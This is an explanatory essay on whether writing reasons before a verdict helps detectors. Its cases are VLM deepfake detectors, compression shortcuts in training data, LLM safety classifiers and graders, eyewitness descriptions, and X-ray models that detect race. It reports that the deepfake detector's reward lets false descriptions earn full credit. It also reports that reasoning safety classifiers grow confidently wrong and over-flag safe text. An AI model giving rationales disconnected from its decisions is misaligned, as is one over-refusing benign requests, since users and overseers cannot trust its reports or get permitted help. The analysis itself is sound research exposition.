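The detector gets its information about an image from two encoders, networks that turn each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers. One is a specialist that had already learned to detect deepfakes. The other is the ordinary vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, the VLM that proved insensitive to pixel traces in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL receives both sets of numbers along with the question and produces the verdict itself:

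y = L(f(D(x)), V(x), T(s))

Here x is the image, D the specialist, V the vision encoder, T(s) the question, and L the language model. The layer f converts the specialist's numbers into a format that L can take as input. The specialist is frozen, meaning that training never changes it. Because D already supplies forensic detail, V does not need to specialize too and can keep its general knowledge.

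In the first stage of training, the prompt asks whether the image is a deepfake and requests a one-word answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The detector takes the scores for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a probability:

p = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. For each training image, the model writes four responses, each with a description of the image followed by a verdict. A response earns 1 point for following the required layout, plus 0.01 × (1 − |l − p|), where l is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real image. Training then compares the four responses with one another:

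advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the image is fake, and all four responses follow the layout and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 that it is fake. Their advantages are 0.94, 0.57, −0.19 and −1.32, so training makes the first two responses more likely and the other two less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.01, so that factor matters only while the model is still learning the layout.

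The reward for a description depends on whether the verdict that follows it is correct, not on whether the description is true. This spares the team from collecting written explanations, which most deepfake datasets lack, but it also means a false description can earn the full reward.

After training, the detector can either write a description and then decide, or answer "yes" or "no" directly, as in the first stage. Hopf and colleagues recommend the direct mode for detection, so the descriptions serve mainly to train the detector.

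### How much the exercise helped

The team used DF40, a collection of fakes made with 40 methods. They trained the detector on the part based on FaceForensics++ and tested it on the part based on Celeb-DF, so the underlying footage was also new to the detector.

| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 89.85% |
| VLM alone, yes/no training | 76.22% |
| Specialist and language model, without the vision encoder | 91.56% |
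| Both encoders, yes/no training | 93.32% ± 0.44 |
| The same, then further yes/no training | 93.03% ± 0.64 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the verdict first | 93.23% ± 0.47 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the description first | 93.50% ± 0.42 |
| The description-first model, writing descriptions at test time | 81.63% |

The figures after ± show the variation over six runs. Most of the improvement came from combining the encoders, which raised the AUC by 3.47 points over the specialist alone. The description stage added 0.18 points.

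A gain that small could easily be chance. The description stage improved five of the six models, but six fair coin tosses give at least five heads 11% of the time. Hopf and colleagues call the difference "not statistically conclusive".

The first version of their paper, from May 2026, reported a larger gain of 0.61 points, from 93.34% to 93.95%. The later runs varied enough that two single runs would typically differ by about that much by chance. The gain was also uneven, with AUC rising by 1.99 points on faces with altered expressions and by 0.31 on wholly generated faces, but falling by 0.47 on face swaps.

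The verdict-first control is the most informative comparison because it keeps the reinforcement learning and changes only whether the verdict or the description comes first. The verdict-first model scored 0.27 points lower than the description-first one. Hopf and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning alone slightly hurts performance and that writing descriptions first makes up for it. The ranking of the results fits that explanation, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error.

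The experiment better supports a weaker claim, that a detector can learn to explain itself without measurably harming its direct verdicts. It doesn't show that describable flaws are enough for good detection, because the specialist's unnamed features feed into every verdict, before and after the description stage, and the VLM scored only 76.22% without them. On its own, the VLM also overfitted more than any other model, so adding the description stage to it would better test whether descriptions help prevent overfitting.

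In *REVEAL*, Cao, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran eight existing forensic tools on each training image, including tools for the frequency spectrum, pixel noise and shadows. A large VLM merged the results into a written chain of evidence, and a smaller model learned from 60,000 of these chains to write its evidence before its verdict. Cao and colleagues report that it outperformed other detectors on unfamiliar datasets. The detectors also differed in model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing evidence. Hopf and colleagues' smaller but better controlled result therefore carries more weight here. REVEAL also doesn't use the forensic tools once training begins, so it has to write about frequency spectra that no tool has computed for it.

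### Why writing the description first lowered the score

When Hopf and colleagues' finished model had to write a description before each verdict, its AUC fell by almost 12 points. The loss was between 11 and 13 points for every type of fake. Each verdict also took nearly five times as much computation with a description as without one.

According to the team, the model commits to an answer while writing. After a paragraph about unnatural eyes, the probability of "yes" is close to 100%, and after one about natural features it is close to 0%. Many scores then become equal, which lowers the AUC. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three real images score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Every fake outranks every real image, so the AUC is 100%. If the detector rounds each score to 0 or 1, the third fake ties with all three real images. Ties count as half, so the AUC drops to 7.5 out of 9, or 83%,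 although no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 has changed.

Extreme scores could therefore account for a large drop in AUC, but the descriptions might also lead the model to wrong verdicts. The AUC alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but rounding the direct-mode scores to 0 or 1 would help. If their AUC also fell to about 82%, the extreme scores would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed well above that, the text must be changing verdicts for the worse.

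### Whether the descriptions relate to the verdicts

Hopf and colleagues looked for signs that the description stage had changed what the model relies on. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of features, to measure how far the model's internal features moved when the fakes came from a different generator and how far they moved when the underlying footage changed. If a model relies on the fingerprints of particular generators, changing the generator should move its features a lot relative to changing the footage. The ratio of the first distance to the second fell from 0.525 to 0.479 after the description stage, as expected under the hypothesis.

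The ratio fell by 9%, but it is an indirect measure and would also fall if the model had become more sensitive to changes of footage. Repeating the measurement on the verdict-first model would show whether the descriptions or the reinforcement learning caused the change.

The team also tested 50 images that the model had classified correctly. They masked either the region cited in the description or a comparable region of the face, then measured the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. This error was 45% larger when they masked the cited region. If masking the other region left an error of 2%, for example, masking the cited one would leave 2.9%, so the verdict need not change. The test suggests that the regions cited in the descriptions affect the model's output, but it can't show why. The eyes might be described as "unnatural", for example, when the model was responding to a pixel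 trace in them.

The checks on the truth of the descriptions were small:

- Three computer-vision experts rated ten of the model's descriptions and ten written by people. The averages were 3.57 and 3.83 out of 5. The team had picked images that the model classified correctly.
- Google's Gemini compared the model's descriptions of 40 images with human ones and found no flaw in common for 7.5% of them, or three images.
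- Gemini also checked the individual claims in 20 descriptions and judged that the image supported 95.7% of them.

These results look much better than the wrong-evidence rates that Zhou, Luo and colleagues found in other face detectors, but those researchers used a stricter standard. They failed an image if the detector gave even one unsupported or vague reason. In the 40-image check here, an explanation passed if it shared one flaw with a human description, and the model often gives vague reasons, such as eyes that look a little too perfect or lighting that seems unnatural.

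### Compression as a false sign of authenticity

The description stage is based on the idea that cues without names are often tied to one dataset. The evidence for that idea is much stronger than the evidence that descriptions help, and some of the best comes from file formats.

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of waves. It then rounds each wave's strength to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40. Lower quality settings use larger steps. The rounding leaves faint patterns in the pixels. The file's header lists the step sizes in a quantisation table. PNG, another common format, stores every pixel exactly.

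Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six datasets used to train image detectors. In all six, the real pictures were entirely or mostly JPEGs, while the fakes were uncompressed. A detector could do well on such data by labeling compressed pictures as real.

To find out whether detectors do this, the team trained classifiers on GenImage, which contains fakes from eight generators. When the team compressed the fakes, the classifiers mistook many of them for photographs. But compression can also destroy the traces that a generator leaves, so the team then tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces to lose. One classifier recognised 80.45% of them as real. After light compression (quality 95) it recognised 94.84%, and after heavy compression (quality 60) it recognised all of them. The classifier must therefore have been treating compression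 itself as a sign that an image was real.

A detector could also use image size to tell fakes from real photographs. Fakes from the generator BigGAN all measure 128 × 128 pixels, and a classifier trained on them did well on most real photographs but poorly on very small ones.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed both shortcuts from the training data. They selected real photographs saved at quality 96, compressed the fakes once at the same setting, and matched the image sizes. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for one type of network and from 74.09% to 85.83% for another, although the new training set was less than a quarter of the original size. The classifiers can therefore use some other, unnamed cue to separate real from generated images, and the shortcuts had kept them from learning it properly.

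Classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images had seemed to work very well on images from Wukong, another generator. But both generators produce 512 × 512 pixel images, and accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points once image size no longer helped the classifiers.

Cleaner data improved these classifiers by about 11 points, even though they output only a score. They started from a lower base than Hopf and colleagues' detector, so the gains are not directly comparable. But the experiment shows that a detector can stop relying on a shortcut without being trained to explain its decisions.

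### Telling a bias from a weakness

A detector may do badly on compressed images because compression has erased its evidence or because it takes compression as evidence. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate these cases by measuring how a change to an image moves the detector's score:

shift = score after the change − score before it

Scores run from 0 for real to 1 for fake. If compression only hides the evidence, scores for real images should rise towards 0.5 and scores for fakes should fall towards it. If the detector is biased, both sets of scores move in the same direction.

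The team confirmed this by training the same classifier three times on 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes. The table shows the mean shifts over a range of JPEG qualities.

| Training files | Shift for real images | Shift for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only the real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Only the fakes compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 |

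The usual robustness test compresses all the test images equally and measures how much accuracy drops. It gave very similar results for the two biased classifiers, although one had learned to associate compression with real images and the other with fake ones.

Ricker and colleagues applied the method to six published detectors and found none that was free of bias across compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grey. Measuring accuracy alone could miss this bias. As compression increased, the detector AIDE's scores moved towards "real" for both classes, yet its accuracy and AUC rose on one pair of datasets. B-Free, whose developers generate each training fake from a real photograph so that the two match, gave stable scores under light and moderate JPEG compression. Its scores were less stable on a second pair of datasets, especially for fakes.

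Hopf and colleagues did not test how much such processing shifts their detector's scores. Comparing those shifts before and after the description stage would test their hypothesis more directly than a difference of a fraction of a point in AUC, because a detector that had learned to rely on describable flaws should react less to compression.

### Re-encoding the test images

A biased test set can make a detector look good even if its training data were sound. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (September 2026), Singh, Verma and colleagues audited a detection system they had built and deployed. They had tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, an older generator. When a reviewer prompted them to check the files, they examined 250 from each class and found that all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another. A program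 could therefore sort the two classes by reading only the file headers.

The best single detector in the audit had an AUC of 0.9961 on these faces. On 80 screenshots, half of the system's verdicts were wrong and that detector's AUC was 0.4563 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.59), which is consistent with chance. Taking screenshots may have removed the compression cue by processing real and fake pictures the same way. Alternatively, the detector, which had trained on a generator similar to StyleGAN, may have failed on a new kind of image. Singh and colleagues note that re-encoding both classes of faces identically and scoring them again would distinguish between these explanations, but they had not done this.

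Zhou and Wang (2026) did run this control in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, using 1,500 images from GenImage. They saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95 and compared the results with those from the originals. The detectors they tested compute a fixed score and need no training on real and fake examples. One score is the reconstruction error that AEROBLADE uses, and another measures how far added noise moves an image's features.

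Most of the results held after the control. No detector's overall AUROC changed by more than about 0.01, and the best detector's rose from 0.825 to 0.835. The differences between generators also remained. The noise-based score still tended to rate Stable Diffusion 1.5 fakes as more real than real photographs, with an AUROC of 0.408 before the control and 0.400 after it. The control probably made so little difference because these detectors had never trained on the mismatched files.

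One finding about robustness was implausible. On the original files, heavy compression seemed to improve one version of the reconstruction score from 0.740 to 0.762. After the re-encoding, the improvement was half as large, and almost all of it came from BigGAN's images.

Re-encoding still leaves the files with different compression histories. In Zhou and Wang's test, the photographs had gone through JPEG compression twice and the fakes once, and Grommelt and colleagues warn that a second compression introduces another difference. They avoided this in their own training set by choosing photographs already saved at quality 96 and compressing only the fakes.

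Even after file format is controlled for, a detector can also rely on a different cue from the one users assume. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, saved all their images in the same way and found that detectors recognised photographs with an AI-edited region mainly by a faint trace that the editing model's autoencoder leaves across the whole picture. When they restored the original pixels everywhere outside the generated region, the accuracy of two commercial detection services fell from over 90% to about 55%. Several widely used editing tools can already restore the background in this way.

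## Reasons before the verdict: safety classifiers and eyewitnesses

When Hopf and colleagues' deepfake detector had to describe an image before judging it, its AUC fell to 81.63%, almost 12 points below its score for direct answers. Some of that drop might come from losing visual cues that are hard to put into words. But language models can also do worse when they write reasons about text, and people who describe a face can become worse at picking it out of a line-up.

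### Safety classifiers with and without written reasoning

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini and colleagues at Apple gave language models two classification tasks. In the safety task, the model judges whether a user's request or another model's reply is unsafe. In the other, it reads a question, a reference text and an answer, and judges whether the text supports the answer. Each model did a direct version of both tasks, giving only a verdict, and a reason-first version, giving its reasons before the verdict.

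The team tested five ordinary models from the Llama and Qwen families and three models built to reason at length, including QwQ-32B. For the direct version, they switched off the reasoning of these three by inserting an empty reasoning block. They also tested models with extra training for one of the tasks. They used nine sets of safe and unsafe text and six sets of answers, on subjects ranging from Covid research to company finances.

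The team calculated scores as Hopf and colleagues did, from the probabilities a model assigned to the two possible verdict words. The table shows averages over the test sets, with the reason-first result listed before the direct one.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B trained for safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8% / 40.0% | 46.0% / 62.6% |
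| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% / 80.4% | 0.858 / 0.872 | 8.1% / 31.7% | 40.2% / 59.1% |
| Lynx-8B, trained for unsupported answers | 83.0% / 71.9% | 0.876 / 0.843 | 35.4% / 46.5% | 60.5% / 59.0% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 85.8% / 81.4% | 0.921 / 0.889 | 39.2% / 51.8% | 69.1% / 65.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all four rows but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate. The safety classifier in the first row had learned from about 128,000 examples with written reasoning, yet at that rate it caught nearly three times as many unsafe texts when it skipped the reasoning.

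Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, and some of the gain from reasoning comes from that choice of threshold. On a set of texts from OpenAI, the trained safety classifier was 81.4% accurate with reasoning and 66.6% without it, but its AUROC was higher without reasoning (0.950 versus 0.921). The scores without reasoning ranked the texts better, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff for them. Much of the gain would probably disappear if an operator set the threshold using a few hundred labelled examples.

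On unsupported answers, however, reasoning raised the AUROC as well, so it seems to have improved the judgements themselves. Writing down the steps can help a model check an answer against a reference text, which may involve finding the relevant passage, comparing it with the answer and perhaps doing some arithmetic.

### How errors become certain

Chegini and colleagues also interrupted models after each word or part of a word in their reasoning and read the score. For one harmless request, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average score across all false alarms climbed steadily in both tasks and ended near 100%. Some of that climb follows from the selection, because a case counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 50%, but the selection doesn't require final scores near 100%.

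Confident errors do no extra harm to accuracy, since a wrong verdict counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%. But they do a lot of harm to the detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a test contains 1,000 safe texts and the limit on false alarms is 1%, or ten texts. If 30 safe texts score above 99%, the threshold has to be set even higher, and the detector misses every unsafe text that scores below it.

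The most extreme case was XSTest, a collection designed to expose overcautious models. With reasoning and the default threshold, the trained safety classifier caught 97.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 17.9% of the safe ones. When the threshold was set to limit false alarms to 1%, the classifier caught none of the unsafe replies with reasoning and 78.2% without it.

Reasoning can have this effect even while it removes errors. In the safety task, a Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of those and wrongly flagged 63 others, which cut its false alarms by more than half. Under a strict limit on false alarms, the remaining ones matter most if the model is nearly certain of them.

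Reasoning can raise recall at a strict false-positive limit if it removes almost all the false alarms. On answers about Covid research, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers when it reasoned first. Its recall at 1% false positives was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

### Stated confidence and combined scores

Reading probabilities from inside a model is awkward, so users might prefer to ask the model how sure it is. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the safety task, average recall at 1% false positives using this stated confidence was 10.0% for direct answers and 15.5% with reasoning. Using the word probabilities from the same prompts, it was 30.6% and 16.8%, respectively. On three of the nine test sets, recall from stated confidence was zero at the 1% limit, with or without reasoning.

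The stated numbers and the probabilities ranked the texts in much the same order, with correlations above 0.8. According to the team, the weakness of the stated numbers is that the model uses only a few distinct values. If 3% of safe texts all receive a confidence of 95, no threshold can flag only a third of them. The operator has to either flag them all or set the threshold above 95 and miss every unsafe text that received a 95.

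A better remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. On the Covid answers, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, higher than either score achieved alone. Chegini and colleagues write that the average consistently matches or beats the better of the two, but their tables show some exceptions. For Qwen-32B in the safety task, recall was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% for the average. Accuracy, in the same order, was 81.8%, 80.5% and 82.2%. The average recovered most of the lost recall and kept the gain in accuracy, but it requires running the model twice. The team gives no averaged result for the trained safety classifier, whose recall fell to 13.8%.

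Averaging also means that the written reasons may not explain the verdict. Half of the combined score comes from a direct judgement made without reasons, so the classifier can flag a text that the written reasoning describes as safe. AlignGemini has the same problem, because its pixel branch can flag an image that the system's written rationale describes as authentic.

### Why the loss doesn't prove that there are unnamed cues

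The experiments don't establish that the direct scores draw on cues the model can't put into words. A reason-first classifier still has access to the whole input when it produces its verdict, so writing the reasons first doesn't exclude any cue.

Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also restored some of the recall. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, its reason-first recall rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. The instruction adds no evidence about the requests, so it can only change how the model uses the evidence it has, including how readily it gives extreme scores.

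It is harder to tell why averaging works. Direct scores may preserve fine distinctions that are lost in reasoning, or they may reflect cues that the reasoning misses. Training a separate classifier on the written reasons alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Other classifiers and graders

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, by Na, compares two ways of training a model, whereas Chegini and colleagues compared two ways of using one already trained. Na trained one version of a small Llama model to write reasoning and then a verdict, and another to write only the verdict, using the same 127,465 examples for both. Over three runs of each, F1 averaged 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so the reasoning made no measurable difference. T5, an older kind of model, scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without, but Na gives that result less weight, suspecting a problem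 with how such models generate text.

As in Na's other study, making a reasoning classifier rewrite its reasons changed few of its verdicts (5.08%). Na also used a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the numbers a network computes internally. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the model decides first and then justifies its decision.

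That seems to conflict with the climb from 9% to 99%, but Chegini and colleagues followed only false alarms, and they measured the probability of the verdict word, not the network's internal state. A model could decide early how to classify a text and still become more certain as it writes. It's also possible that false alarms are atypical and that reasoning causes some of them.

Graders, which rate the quality of another model's answers, show the same loss of fine distinctions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested four models from 2024 that rate answers from 1 to 9. The final score can be either the most probable rating or the average of all nine, weighted by their probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of graders, from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most probable rating and from 72.7% to 79.3%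 with the average. The gain was larger with the average, which also uses the probabilities of the other ratings. This suggests that reasoning had removed useful information from those probabilities too.

Across the four models, direct scoring did better in 30 of 40 comparisons when the researchers used the average. But when a grader had to say which of two answers was better, reasoning usually helped the smaller models. Without it, one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on another test. Comparing two long answers in one step may be too hard for such a model, so the help from reasoning may outweigh the loss of detail in the score.

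Search engines use rerankers to score how relevant each document is to a query, and many documents are only partly relevant. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) reports that reasoning consistently made rerankers less accurate, especially larger ones, because they became worse at expressing partial relevance. Combining the results of several lines of reasoning didn't close the gap, so the problem isn't just that a single line happens to commit to one side. If it were, combining several should have restored most of the intermediate scores.

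The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from them. *Think Twice* (2025) describes a reward model with 14 billion parameters that reasons in two rounds before scoring. It averaged 84.2% on three tests, against 78.8% for a direct scorer with 70 billion parameters. The direct scorer did better on RewardBench (95.1% against 92.1%) but much worse on RM-Bench (70.9% against 85.9%). A smaller reasoning model with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.3%, worse than even the weaker direct scorers.

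These reward models differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a system that reasons first can be an excellent grader. *Think Twice* attributes the advantage to detecting subtle flaws in an argument better, a task where working through the steps should help.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tried to predict when reasoning would hurt AI models by testing them on six tasks from psychology in which deliberation makes people perform worse. Reasoning also made the models worse at face recognition, one of the six tasks, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). In a separate set of visual tests, *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning hurt models on perceptual and spatial tasks and helped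 them on logical ones. The idea that words can interfere with seeing comes from an experiment on eyewitnesses.

### Describing a bank robber

In 1990, the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to find the robber in a line-up of eight photographs. Of those who had not described the robber, 64% picked the right man, compared with 39% of those who had. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

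Later experiments gave mixed results, and the average effect was much smaller. To settle the matter, dozens of laboratories agreed to repeat the experiment with the original video and photographs, and to publish whatever they found. Their joint paper, *Registered Replication Report* (2014), gives results for two versions of the procedure:

- When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, describing lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points.
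- When they waited 20 minutes, described the robber and then saw the line-up immediately, it lowered them by 16 points.

The laboratories tested two versions because of a mistake. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) recounts checking the plan for the first round without noticing that the description came too early. The replication team had not yet analysed any results when the error was discovered, and it agreed to run a second round with the original timing. If it had stopped after the first round, psychologists might have concluded that the effect was negligible. The 95% interval for the smaller effect runs from 0.9 to 7.2 points.

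The mistake was useful, but it left the reason for the difference unclear, because moving the description changes both the delay between the video and the description and the delay between the description and the line-up. People's memory of the face may fade before they describe it, so that they write a poor description and then rely on it. Or describing the face may put people in the habit of examining separate features, which wears off if the line-up comes later. Schooler points out that the first possibility is more worrying for the police, because witnesses usually give a description some time after the crime and see a line-up some time after that.

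### Worse recognition or more caution

Every line-up in the replication contained the robber, so a witness who picked nobody was always wrong. A drop in correct identifications could therefore mean that people had become worse at recognising him or just less willing to choose. Schooler notes that describing the robber led more people to answer "not present" but did not lead more people to pick an innocent man, which fits greater caution.

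In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes separated the two explanations by also showing some people line-ups without the robber. About 3,900 people took part in four experiments. Two used line-ups of six photographs, and two used showups, in which the witness sees one photograph and says whether it shows the culprit.

Calculating an AUC requires a range of thresholds. A computer program's scores provide these, and for witnesses the team used confidence. They first counted only the most confident identifications, then added less confident ones step by step. At each step, they compared the share of people who correctly identified the robber with the share who identified an innocent suspect. The line-ups had no designated innocent suspect, so the team estimated the second share by dividing the number of wrong picks from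 line-ups without the robber by six.

The table gives the result for people who described the robber before the result for those who did not.

| Description and test | Correct identifications | False identifications | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, line-up | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | 0.183 / 0.153 |
| After 20 minutes, line-up | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | 0.096 / 0.155 |
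| Straight after the video, single photograph | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | 0.756 / 0.735 |
| After 20 minutes, single photograph | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | 0.70 / 0.77 |

The areas for line-ups cover only part of the curve, so they are much smaller than those for single photographs and can't be compared with them. The difference in area was statistically significant in both experiments with a delayed description, but in neither experiment with an immediate one.

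The third row shows how caution can look like poor recognition. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 8 points, which would have counted as verbal overshadowing in 1990. But it also lowered false identifications by 11 points, and the area under the curve hardly changed. People had raised their threshold for identifying someone, but could still tell the robber from other men about as well as before.

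After a delay, people chose less often and also became worse at telling guilty from innocent. So the original effect is real, but only the second change is a loss of accuracy in the sense that matters for a detector.

Describing the robber didn't make confident identifications much less reliable. Wilson and colleagues calculated how often suspects identified with high confidence were guilty, assuming half of all suspects were guilty. For line-ups after a delay, the figure was 91% among people who had described the robber and 95% among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For single photographs after a delay, it was 87% in both groups. A juror would learn more from how confident the witness was when making the identification than from whether the witness had described the face beforehand.

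Describing a face made people more hesitant, whereas written reasoning raised the safety classifiers' confidence in their mistakes. A police force that wants to avoid false identifications could tolerate hesitant witnesses, but an operator can do little with a classifier whose errors look just like its best verdicts.

### What a description leaves out

Wilson and colleagues suspected that delayed descriptions do harm because they are too general. They chose ten words that helped to distinguish the robber from the other men in the photographs, such as "chin" and "wavy", and ten that did not, such as "white" and "male". People who wrote immediately used more of the distinguishing words than people who waited 20 minutes, but both groups used about the same number of general words. A description such as "white male with dark hair" does not help a witness choose among six white men with dark hair.

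To measure how much the descriptions conveyed, the team gave one each to 128 students who hadn't seen the video and asked them to pick the robber from eight photographs. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the students who read an immediate description, 14% picked the right man, compared with 3% of those who read a delayed one.

Even the better descriptions were therefore almost useless to someone else, although about half of the people who had seen the video could pick the robber from a line-up. Most of what a witness knows about a face seems to be missing from the description. Checking whether someone else can identify the robber from a description is the same kind of test as training a classifier on a detector's reasons alone, and it gives much better evidence of unnamed cues than the drop in the safety classifiers' recall does.

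However, a line-up is a hard test of a description. The other men are supposed to resemble the culprit, so the general part of the description doesn't help readers identify him. The same text might work well for picking the robber out of a crowd. The 14% figure is also uncertain because each group had only about 64 readers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 25%.

If witnesses rely on their own descriptions, the result follows from the data-processing inequality, since the descriptions leave so much out. An immediate description contains a little more and does less harm. But the experiments don't prove that witnesses do this. Wilson and colleagues also can't rule out that people rely less on a description they give immediately than on one they give later, and they suggest adding another 20-minute delay to test this. In the meantime, they advise police to take descriptions as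 soon as possible.

Paying attention to separate features can mislead a witness with a vague memory, but it can help one who has several faces in view. Wilson and colleagues base their explanation on a theory of why line-ups work better than single photographs. According to this theory, a witness who sees several faces side by side can ignore the features they share and concentrate on the ones that differ. In the experiments with an immediate description, high-confidence identifications were right more than 90% of the time for line-ups and about 80% for single photographs.

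Forensic examiners who compare two photographs have an even easier task in this respect, because they don't depend on memory at all. An examiner who writes that two ears have the same shape can look at both ears again and correct the note or notice something it left out. A witness who writes "dark hair, medium build" can't look at the robber's face again to check the description.

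## X-rays: race and pain read from cues that radiologists cannot name

Radiologists rarely face the eyewitness's problems of memory and vague wording, because they can look at an X-ray for as long as they need and have an established vocabulary for what it shows. Even so, neural networks can extract information from X-rays that radiologists can't see, the best-known example being the patient's race.

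### Detecting race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University. Together these contain about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients. The team tested each model on unseen images from the collection it was trained on and on the other two collections. They also trained models on CT scans and on images of the breast, neck and hand.

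| Images | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | Not reported |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | Not reported |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not reported |

The chest X-ray models distinguished between Asian, Black and White patients, while the other models distinguished only between Black and White patients. According to Gichoya and colleagues, radiologists tacitly believe that recognising race from such images is almost impossible. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists perform at chance on the task.

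### Testing the obvious explanations

Race is correlated with body build, illness and other things that an X-ray might show. The team checked whether each of these could predict race by itself, and whether the images still revealed race when it was held constant or removed:

- **Body mass.** Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Within groups of patients with similar body mass, the image models still scored between 0.92 and 0.99.
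- **Disease.** The recorded diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. On X-rays with no recorded finding, the image model scored between 0.91 and 0.95.
- **Bone density.** Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. When the team clipped the brightest pixels, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert.
- **Breast density.** Density and age together gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms themselves.

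A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65 on the Emory patients, while the image models scored above 0.95. Race also remained detectable when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

These tests rule out the recorded versions of the explanations, such as diagnosis codes, more firmly than the explanations themselves, such as disease. A record may list heart failure as present or absent, but an X-ray shows how large the heart is, so an image could reveal more about race through disease than the diagnosis codes do. In the paper, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which suggests caution about ruling out disease. However, balancing the data may have left fewer images to train on, which would also lower the score.

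### Images that nobody can read

To find out where in the images the information was, Gichoya and colleagues trained models on images filtered by frequency to different degrees. A low-pass filter keeps the gradual changes in brightness that make up broad shapes and removes fine detail. A high-pass filter does the opposite.

Models trained on low-pass images did well until the pictures were very blurred. High-pass filtering left models performing well even when no recognisable structure remained and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. With other kinds of damage, the AUC fell to 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, and it was still better than chance when the whole X-ray was reduced to 4 × 4 pixels.

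The cue was also spread across the image. When the team divided each X-ray into nine parts, models usually performed almost as well on a single part as on the whole image. The AUC was still at least 0.67 after the team covered the regions that had seemed most important to a model.

The cue is therefore real, unnamed and present in many forms at once, which makes it very hard to remove by cropping or blurring. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and the cue isn't necessarily biological. It could come from differences in medical care or in how hospitals take X-rays, as well as from differences in anatomy. The experiments also don't show that the cue helps with diagnosis. The team worries that a disease detector could pick up the cue and base its results partly on a patient's race.

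### When age and sex stand in for race

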